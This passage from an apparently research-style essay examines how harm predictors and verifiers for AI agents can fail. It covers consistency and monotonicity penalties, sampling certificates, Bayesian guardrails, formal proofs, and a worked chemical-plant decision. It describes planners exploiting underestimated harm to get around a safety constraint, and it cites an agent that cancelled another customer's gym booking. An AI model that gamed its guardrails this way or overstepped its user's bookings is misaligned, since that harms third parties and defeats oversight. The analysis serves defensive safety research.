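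Mislabeled checks are a practical danger. Paleka and colleagues used language models to generate groups of related questions, then used a separate call to reject groups that lacked the intended logical relation, such as a pair in which one question was not the negation of the other. Any such filter misses some errors. A few bad checks do little damage in random sampling, but a search for large residuals will collect them. Suppose a million checks include 1,000 mislabeled ones, all with large residuals, and 100 genuine contradictions. About 91% of the worst failures would then be false alarms, and training on them would make the predictor less coherent.

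A search that finds no contradictions may still have missed some. A designer could at least estimate how many remain with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find 200 and 150 contradictions, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000, so about 680 are still unknown. The estimate is too low if some contradictions are hard for both searches to find, as those involving the strangest accidents probably are.

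### What monotonicity penalties leave behind

Researchers have tested aimed penalties most thoroughly on a simpler law, monotonicity. A network is monotonic in a feature if increasing that feature, with everything else fixed, never lowers the output. For example, a bank might want a predicted loan limit never to fall as income rises. Like a consistency check, a monotonicity check compares several answers from one network and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues is an inequality of the same kind, that Q(a) can't exceed Q(b) if a implies b.

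*Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) shows that the points where a penalty is applied determine the region in which the network is monotonic, and that earlier penalties produced networks that were monotonic only in a small part of the input space. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) applies its penalty at the training examples, while other designs use random points from the whole input space. The 2019 penalty is based on the sum of the network's slopes in the chosen features, so a positive slope in one feature can offset a violation in another. For example, slopes of 2 and −1 add up to 1.

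A designer who tested such a network only where the penalty had acted could therefore judge it far too favorably. When there are many features, random points can miss the real examples completely. If there were 250 features and real examples fell in the lower half of each feature's range, a random point would have less than one chance in 10⁷⁵ of landing among them. A program that builds harm queries by combining actions, tools and settings at random could miss realistic accidents in the same way.

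*Monotonicity Regularization* proposes applying the penalty at mixtures of training examples and random points, so that it covers more of the input space. Mixing is simple when the inputs are numbers, but two questions in ordinary language have no midpoint, and the average of a model's internal representations of them may not correspond to any question.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) combines a training penalty with a proof that the network's slope is never negative. Training penalizes negative slopes at 1,024 fresh random points per step. Then a solver looks for the smallest slope anywhere in the input range. If that slope is negative, the program gives the penalty more weight and trains again. With the plain penalty, the smallest slope was always slightly below zero, even after thousands of steps of sampling. The researchers had to add a small margin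 to the penalty before networks would pass.

This fix doesn't carry over to the product rule. Monotonicity is an inequality, so a network can satisfy it by a margin that keeps small errors from violating it. The product rule is an equality, so it allows no such margin.

The solver also found a violation that simpler tests missed. In data on criminal defendants, a network passed when the researchers varied each relevant feature alone but failed when several changed together, much as the three contradictory statements passed every check on pairs. An exact search needs at least one yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit and becomes impractical at around 1,000 of them, far fewer than a language model has. The researchers verify deeper networks two layers at a time, but this can reject a network even though it is monotonic.

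*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) uses a solver during training. For each training example, the solver finds the worst violation of monotonicity among inputs that differ from it only in the monotonic features. The program adds those inputs to the data with labels that reduce the violation, retrains the network, and repeats. Before this retraining, up to half of the cars in a fuel-economy dataset had a violation, and the highest share in any of the experiments was 98%.

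The treatment reduced the number of violations at test examples by 62% on average, and it removed all of them only in some cases. This is strong evidence that aimed training generalizes but leaves gaps. On average, more than a third of the violations remained even though the solver searched exactly around every training example and the test examples came from the same dataset. A rare accident would probably be less similar to the training examples than these test cases were.

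Sivaraman and colleagues guarantee monotonicity by searching again when a user asks for a prediction. One version returns the highest output found among all inputs whose output should be no higher than the query's. Suppose a predictor gives a harm probability of 0.4 for a spill of one liter and 0.01 for two liters. If no spill under two liters has an estimate above 0.4, the procedure returns 0.4 for two liters as well, since a larger spill should not be safer. This added only a few seconds per prediction in small networks, while searching for the worst violation anywhere took 48 minutes. The guarantee holds for a query even if training never sampled anything like it. The more recent penalty in *DIM* (2025) has no such guarantee, and the paper measures compliance as the share of neighboring pairs of predictions that follow the expected trend.

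### A planner that searches for low estimates

All of these methods target queries that the designer expects. But once the predictor is in use, a planner may choose the queries that matter based on the predictor's answers.

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 equally harmful actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm. If the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the planner's choice depends only on those errors, and the lowest of them will be, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations below zero. If the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds and the true probability of harm is 0.01, the predicted probability for the chosen action will be about 0.0002. The predictor can therefore be badly wrong about the action the planner carries out even though it is unbiased over all 10,000.

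With normal errors, a longer search makes this only slightly worse, but rare, large errors behave differently. A second predictor could be exactly right except on one action in 10,000, which it underestimates by 100 times the standard deviation of the first predictor's errors. Both predictors would have the same mean squared error, because 100² / 10,000 = 1.

| Actions considered | Average underestimate for the chosen action with normal errors, in standard deviations | Chance that the search includes an underestimate of 100 standard deviations, with rare errors |
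|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | almost 100% |

If the reserved share had kept the typical error at 0.01 in log-odds, a predictor with normally distributed errors would be harmless even after a million candidates. A predictor with rare, large errors would sometimes be off by 1, which lowers the apparent odds of harm almost threefold. A training average doesn't distinguish these two predictors. It also measures contradictions, whereas the planner exploits any underestimate, even a perfectly coherent one.

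Real actions differ in how harmful they are, so a planner that looks for low estimates also finds actions that really are safer. Suppose the true log-odds of harm have a standard deviation of 3 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the one with the lowest estimate has true log-odds about 11 below the mean on average, and its estimate is too low by only about 1.2, so the search does far more good than damage. The danger is greatest when all the useful plans carry similar risks, or when the planner is optimizing for something else and the harm estimate is only a constraint to get around.

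Bengio and colleagues' design allows some selection of this kind. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and sometimes several forecasts would each remain accurate once published. In that case, Requirement 5.19 lets the surrounding program choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, provided the rule is explicit and audited. Choosing between two equally harmful options this way underestimates the harm by only 0.56 standard deviations on average, but an agent that searches thousands of plans is a much harder test.

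A predictor with low average error can still lead a planner to choose the most dangerous action. Suppose 9,999 actions each have a harm probability of 0.01, which the predictor reports correctly, and one has a probability of 0.9, which it reports as 0.001. The mean squared error is only 0.00008, but a planner that minimizes reported harm will always pick the dangerous action. Requiring a lower error would exclude this case, but with a trillion actions the error would have to be below 10⁻¹².

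Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which concerns models that learn to score an agent's behavior. If such a model's expected error is low enough, optimizing for its scores is guaranteed to produce nearly the best possible behavior. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a model can reach that level and still lead the agent to behave badly.

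### Limiting the search, retraining and ensembles

One reply is to limit how hard the planner searches. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposes choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of an ordinary distribution of actions. If the planner chooses from the best 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution, so the expected value of any nonnegative loss rises at most 100-fold. This is a density-ratio bound whose ratio the designer controls. In the example with one dangerous action, the planner would choose it 1% of the time instead of always.

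The benefit is smaller for normal errors, where the average underestimate falls from 3.85 to about 2.7 standard deviations. The bound also helps only if 100 times the expected harm under the ordinary distribution is acceptable. Fluri and colleagues find that similar failures can persist when training keeps an agent close to a reference policy, a more common way to limit optimization.

A designer could also retrain the predictor on the actions the planner chooses. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a version of this idea, DAgger, in 2011 for systems that imitate an expert. An imitator trained only on the expert's path can drift into unfamiliar situations, where its errors add up. In DAgger, the imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the designer retrains the imitator on those answers. For a harm predictor, each round would remove the underestimates the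 planner has found, and the planner would then search for others.

The consistency penalty can't fully replace the expert, because it corrects the harm estimate for a chosen action only if that estimate contradicts something else. Waiting for the harm to occur would provide the missing label, but allowing the harm is unacceptable. The Scientist AI design also forbids training the predictor on gradients generated by its own deployed outputs, although later observations may enter the dataset for a new training run. Designers could run the planner in simulation and add checks on the actions it chooses. But that would make π depend on the predictor's own harm estimates, and it is unclear whether such a π could satisfy the symmetry in Requirement 5.17.

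Ensembles make it harder for a planner to exploit one predictor's errors. If five predictors have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the underestimate from 3.85 to 1.7 standard deviations of a single predictor. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 3.0. A more cautious designer could use the highest of the five harm estimates, so that a dangerous action passes only if all five underestimate its harm.

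*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Training five predictors with the same π would neglect the same queries in each, so all five might well agree that an unfamiliar action is safe. Varying π between them would make it less likely that the same query is neglected in all five.

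## What a safety verifier can soundly assume

Ensembles, retraining and limited searches all make a planner less likely to exploit a bad harm estimate, but a verifier has to prove that the probability of harm stays below a limit. Every premise in the proof must therefore be true under conditions that somebody can state and check. Much of what developers know about a predictor trained with a consistency penalty doesn't meet this standard, but some does.

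### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

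Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers and world models on separate scales. For verifiers, informal testing is at level 1, and level 9 requires a sound bound, meaning that the probability of failure never exceeds the verifier's figure. For world models, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They would put a learned Bayesian posterior over theories, the idea behind Scientist AI, at about level 2 if it works. A network that answers in one pass, without showing the theories behind its answer, seems closer to level 1.

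The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Funded projects*). The original 2024 plan was that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs of safety. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its planned work on specialised machine learning because it expected general models to gain the same abilities soon anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and starts with cybersecurity.

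Software is a good place to start with verification because engineers can describe exactly what a program does. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Epidemics and economies are much harder to describe, and Ammann suggests that verification in such fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof would establish coherence, but accuracy would need other evidence.

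### What a proof about every action needs

Suppose a guardrail permits any action with an estimated harm below 0.01. To prove that permitted actions are reasonably safe, a verifier needs a statement such as this:

for every action a, if Q(harm|a) < 0.01, then P(harm|a) < 0.02

Here P is the correct probability. A single permitted action with a correct probability of 0.5 makes the statement false, even if the statement is true of a trillion others. The verifier therefore needs a limit on the error in every conditional probability that could lead it to permit an action, and an average over sampled checks doesn't provide one. The limit only has to cover underestimates, since an overestimate may block a useful action but can't make the proof wrong.

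Long plans need even tighter limits on the model's error at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a verifier proves that a plan is safe according to the model, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a harm bound that covers every action. It assumes that one theory in a given list of theories about the world is true. Its guardrail uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any plausible theory, instead of the average prediction. A theory is plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

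For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9. Their shares are 0.6/0.6 = 1, 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. If α is 0.2, the first two theories are plausible and the harm estimate is 0.02. If α is 0.05, all three are plausible and the estimate is 0.9.

By the theorem, if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. This holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, and the theory remains on the plausible list while its posterior stays above that level.

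This guarantee would cover rare actions, even those that a planner picks to defeat the guardrail. But it assumes that the system knows the exact posterior and the exact probability of harm under each theory. A neural network would have to estimate both. If it estimates the probability of harm from a rare action under the true theory at 0.0001 instead of 0.5, the highest estimate on the list could be far too low. The theorem can't justify trust in rarely queried conditionals, because it assumes they are accurate. Bengio and colleagues list correcting such errors as an open problem.

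### How contradictions damage a proof

Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 0.01 and the verifier takes the predictor's answers as exact. One proof splits the possibilities by whether the action causes a leak. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.01 to a leak, 0.1 to harm if there is a leak, and 0 to harm otherwise, so the total probability of harm is 0.001, which is below the limit. A second proof splits them by whether a worker is nearby. The predictor assigns 0.5 to a worker being nearby, 0.1 to harm in that case, and 0 to harm otherwise, so the total is 0.05, which is above the limit. Both calculations are valid, but a program that searches for a proof of safety will stop when it finds the first proof.

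The result is worse if the verifier uses all these answers together and they contradict each other. Verifiers often prove a claim by showing that no counterexample exists, which is how *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines success for the tools in its contest. No probability distribution fits contradictory answers, so no claim about the probabilities can have a counterexample. The verifier could prove both that the probability of harm is below one in a trillion and that it is above 0.99. It must therefore confirm that its premises are consistent before it uses them.

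Small errors can also build up. If an accident requires twenty things to go wrong in sequence, the proof multiplies twenty conditional probabilities. If each is too low by a factor of 1.1, the product is too low by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or 6.7. Independent errors in random directions would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. A proof can't assume this cancellation, especially when all twenty answers come from the same network. To keep the product within 10% of the correct value in the worst case, each probability has to be accurate to about 0.5%.

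### Assuming that the predictor is coherent everywhere

This assumption is unsound for a network trained with a penalty. A finite training run can't establish it, and the language models in the experiments described earlier all contradicted themselves on some questions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also warn that a network's direct answers may be "brittle out of distribution", which is where questions about unusual actions tend to fall.

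A low average loss doesn't prove that a model is fully coherent, or even that every residual is below 1%, which would be enough for many proofs. A verifier can soundly assume full coherence only for models that derive every answer from one joint distribution, and even those can be wrong about the world.

### Sampling certificates

A developer can make a sound claim about how often checks fail. The developer first fixes the predictor, a distribution of checks, and a definition of failure, such as a logarithmic residual above 0.1, and then draws fresh checks independently from that distribution. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n checks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 checks, this is about 5%. So if about 3,000 checks all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one of them fails, that limit rises to about 0.16%. To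 show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, about 3 million checks must all pass.

In a similar example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time, so 95% confidence requires about three million miles. They also note that other drivers might behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars, which would outdate the test results.

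The certificate's strength is that it requires no assumptions about how the network works. However, it applies only to the predictor that the developer tested, so further training invalidates it. Choosing among several predictors also weakens it. If a developer tests 100 versions and deploys one that passes, each version needs about 7,600 successful checks to give the same confidence. A change in the distribution of queries can also multiply the failure rate by up to W, the ratio described earlier.

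The certificate guarantees nothing when someone chooses queries based on the predictor's answers. A planner that looks for low harm estimates may find a failing query every time, even if only one query in 1,000 fails. A developer can allow limited choice by fixing a menu of actions in advance. Suppose the menu has 1,000 kinds of action, and the developer tests each kind with 9,900 checks. If all 9.9 million checks pass, the developer can be 95% confident that every kind has a failure rate below 0.1%. The agent can then choose freely among the kinds, but the details within each kind, such as quantities and wording, must still come from the tested distribution.

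Researchers who verify neural networks make the same distinction between sampling and proof. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, reports that a property holds if its search through samples finds no violation. Its description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

### Checks at run time

A guardrail can also test the relevant query when it arises, as in the earlier example of the mixed cleaners. In the example of the leak and the nearby worker, the predictor's answers imply two different probabilities of harm, 0.001 and 0.05, so at least one answer is wrong and the guardrail has good reason to block the action. The test works even if a planner chose the query.

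However, agreement between the calculations doesn't guarantee that they are right. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.0001 to an action, 0.000001 to the action and harm together, and 0.01 to harm given the action. The product rule holds exactly, but the correct probability of harm given the action could still be 0.5.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio explains why such mistakes are hard to find from inside a network. He distinguishes between including wrong hypotheses, giving hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, and missing a plausible hypothesis altogether. Wrong hypotheses often just make the system too cautious. A missing hypothesis can make it confident that a dangerous action is safe, and sampling from the network won't reveal the gap, because the network gives that hypothesis almost no probability. He proposes searching with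 a more exploratory model and making sure the system considers every theory people have written down. This would help with known dangers but not with dangers nobody has thought of.

The highest of several estimates, such as those from an ensemble, is a sound upper bound only if at least one of them is at or above the true value.

Comparing predictions with new observations provides independent evidence. As an extra layer of defence, Ammann includes a program that checks whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. This check can detect a model that is coherent but wrong, though perhaps only after the action has begun.

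### Bounds from trusted probabilities

If the verifier has reliable figures for common events, it can sometimes limit the probability of harm after a rare action without asking the predictor at all. Harm and the action together can't be more probable than harm alone, so

P(harm|a) = P(a and harm) / P(a) ≤ P(harm) / P(a)

Suppose toxic releases happen in at most one in a million shifts at a certain type of chemical plant, and operators reverse a pump in at least one in a thousand shifts. The probability of a release in a shift with a reversal is then at most 0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.001. If it were higher, shifts with both a reversal and a release would alone make up more than one in a million shifts.

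This bound is sound for every query about the same population of shifts, including queries that a planner chooses, because it holds for every probability distribution that fits the trusted figures. Those figures must come from a reliable source, such as accident records. Three million shifts without a release would support the first figure with 95% confidence. The second is easier to support, since a million shifts would include about 1,000 reversals, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 6%.

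De Finetti showed that coherent probabilities for any number of events restrict the probability of any other event to an interval. A computer can find the ends of this interval by linear programming. The program lists every possible combination of the relevant statements being true or false and gives each an unknown probability. These unknowns can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each trusted figure limits the sum of some of them. The program then finds the largest possible value of P(a and harm) / P(a). Dividing all the unknowns by P(a) makes this a linear problem.

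Extra information can tighten the bound. Suppose records also show that a release occurs during routine cleaning in at least 0.7 per million shifts, and that no shift includes both routine cleaning and a pump reversal. Then at most 0.3 per million shifts can have both a release and a reversal, and the bound falls from 0.001 to 0.0003. With 20 statements, the program has about a million unknowns, which is manageable, but with 300 it again needs a table too large to handle.

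Trusted figures are never exact, so the program should allow each one some tolerance. If both figures in the pump example could be wrong by ε, the bound becomes (0.000001 + ε) / (0.001 − ε):

| Possible error in each figure | Upper bound on harm after a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 0.0005 | 1 (no information) |

An absolute error of 0.0001 makes the bound over 100 times weaker, even though it would be excellent for most forecasts. Relative errors weaken it much less. If both figures could be off by 10%, the bound would rise only to 0.0012. The tolerance must also reflect the real uncertainty in the figures. The program that measures guaranteed betting profits can find the smallest change that would make a set of answers coherent, but the true errors may be much larger.

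The bound is uninformative once the upper limit on the probability of harm reaches the lower limit on the probability of the action. The method therefore works for moderately rare actions but not for actions nobody has ever taken, because records give no positive lower limit on their probability to divide by.

It also fails if the recorded action differs from the proposed one in a way that matters. For example, operators might reverse pumps only after draining the tank. The records would then provide little evidence about what happens when an AI agent reverses a pump with the tank full, even though "reverse the pump" describes both actions.

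### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification treats a trained network as a large mathematical formula. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and a solver proves that the property holds everywhere in the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A successful proof is useful to a safety verifier as a premise because it covers every input in the region, including those that training never sampled and those that an adversary might choose.

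In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues evaluated 13 tools on 3,618 tasks. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but the transformers for image recognition had only 68,000 to 76,000. The designers gave these transformers just two or three layers because larger ones were too hard to verify, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tools had to prove that the classification stays the same when every colour value in a small image changes by at most 1/255. The Gemma model in the experiment on judges is about 400,000 times larger than these transformers.

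Verification tools are improving. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtains tighter limits on the outputs of transformers, with larger gains in deeper networks. An AI coding agent took two months to write the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. A new version of the competition's specification language can describe properties that involve several runs of the same network and products of outputs, both of which the product rule requires. The competition already includes 50 tasks on monotonicity.

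The 2026 rules don't penalise a tool for reporting a violation that holds only if the outputs may be off by up to 0.0001. That tolerance makes sense for image labels but is too large for small probabilities, because it would blur the difference between a harm probability of 0.0001 and one of 0.00001. A specification for a harm predictor should therefore use log-odds.

Specifying a region of language is harder than making the solvers faster. For an image, small changes to the colour values produce pictures that look almost the same. A language model converts words into numbers, but most points in a small region around those numbers don't correspond to any text, and a paraphrase with different words or a different length falls outside the region. The competition's sentence classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, avoids much of this difficulty by taking only 30 numbers as input.

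A verifier can check a finite list of sentences without a solver by testing every one. If a question has ten places with five possible phrases in each, there are about 9.8 million versions. Testing the product rule takes three queries per version, so a computer that answers 1,000 queries a second can test them all in about eight hours, and the result is a proof for that list. But the proof doesn't cover a question if the user adds a remark about their morning coffee. Designers could accept questions only through a form with fixed fields, which would define the possible inputs exactly but limit what users can ask. If another model translated free text into the form, the proof would depend on the translation being right.

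Even a complete proof of this kind is only about the network's answers. It might show that the predictor is coherent on every question in the list, or that its estimate of the harm from a certain action is never below 0.2. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a proof about real outcomes also requires a world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models in a form that solvers can analyse, with a measured error between the simplified model and the original. A proof could use that error as a premise if it held in every relevant situation, not just on average.

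### A decision about one rare action

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant of the type described above. A pipe is blocked, and the agent proposes to reverse the pump while the tank is full. The verifier may approve the action only if it can prove that the probability of a toxic release is at most 0.002. The predictor's direct estimate of this probability is 0.0004.

The verifier can't assume that the predictor is coherent or accurate everywhere, so 0.0004 is only an estimate. The verifier would approve if it could assume both.

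The developer has a sampling certificate showing that fewer than 0.1% of checks on plant operations fail. The certificate doesn't cover this query, because the agent considered 5,000 plans and chose this one partly for its low estimate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about five of those plans could have faulty estimates, and selecting for low estimates makes the agent more likely to choose a plan whose estimate is too low.

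The verifier next compares the direct estimate with one calculated from the two cases where the pump's seal breaks and where it doesn't. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.02 to the seal breaking, and puts the probability of a release at 0.3 if it breaks and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The resulting estimate is 0.0061, which is about 15 times the direct estimate and above the limit. The two estimates contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong, but the verifier can't tell from this which to believe and sets both aside.

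The plant records give a bound of 0.001 for pump reversals in general, which is below the limit. But the agent has proposed reversing a pump with a full tank, which operators have done in as few as two in a million shifts. The bound for that action is 0.000001 / 0.000002 = 0.5, which is far above the limit.

Finally, a solver has proved that the small neural network controlling the pump never raises the pressure above a safe level, provided the tank is at most 40% full. The proof doesn't cover a full tank, so the verifier has no useful bound left and abstains.

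A verifier this strict may block many useful actions, and experiments by Bengio and colleagues in 2024 support this concern. Their agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs it had to learn, and any payoff above a certain level caused an explosion. There were few enough theories to calculate the posterior exactly. With a low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed formal verifier will fail to certify some safe cases once they are complex enough, so the problem can't disappear completely. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example if pressure is building up in the blocked pipe.

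A verifier doesn't have to ban an action because it lacks a proof that the action is safe. In the system Lu and Bengio (2026) propose in *AI Safety*, an action may go ahead, be sent for further checks or human approval, or be replaced by a safer fallback. The specification can also account for the danger of doing nothing. Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen without the action.

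Abstaining can also lead to a better plan. Suppose operators have reversed the pump with a drained tank in at least 0.0009 of shifts. The bound for that action is then 0.000001 / 0.0009 ≈ 0.0011, which is below the limit. If the agent follows the same procedure as the operators, the verifier can approve draining the tank first and then reversing the pump. This takes longer but still clears the pipe.

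Preventing some harmful actions doesn't require a probability estimate. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that cancelled another customer's place in a gym class while trying to move its user up the waiting list. A rule that agents may change only their own user's bookings would have prevented this, and engineers can verify such a rule in ordinary software.

This reply is convincing for industrial plants, software and other settings with good records or exact rules. It is weaker for an agent with broad powers whose most valuable ideas are new. Records give no bound for new actions, so almost all of them would need human approval. If the agent proposed a million actions a day and 1% needed review, people would have to judge 10,000 a day, and their approval would not prove that any of them was safe.
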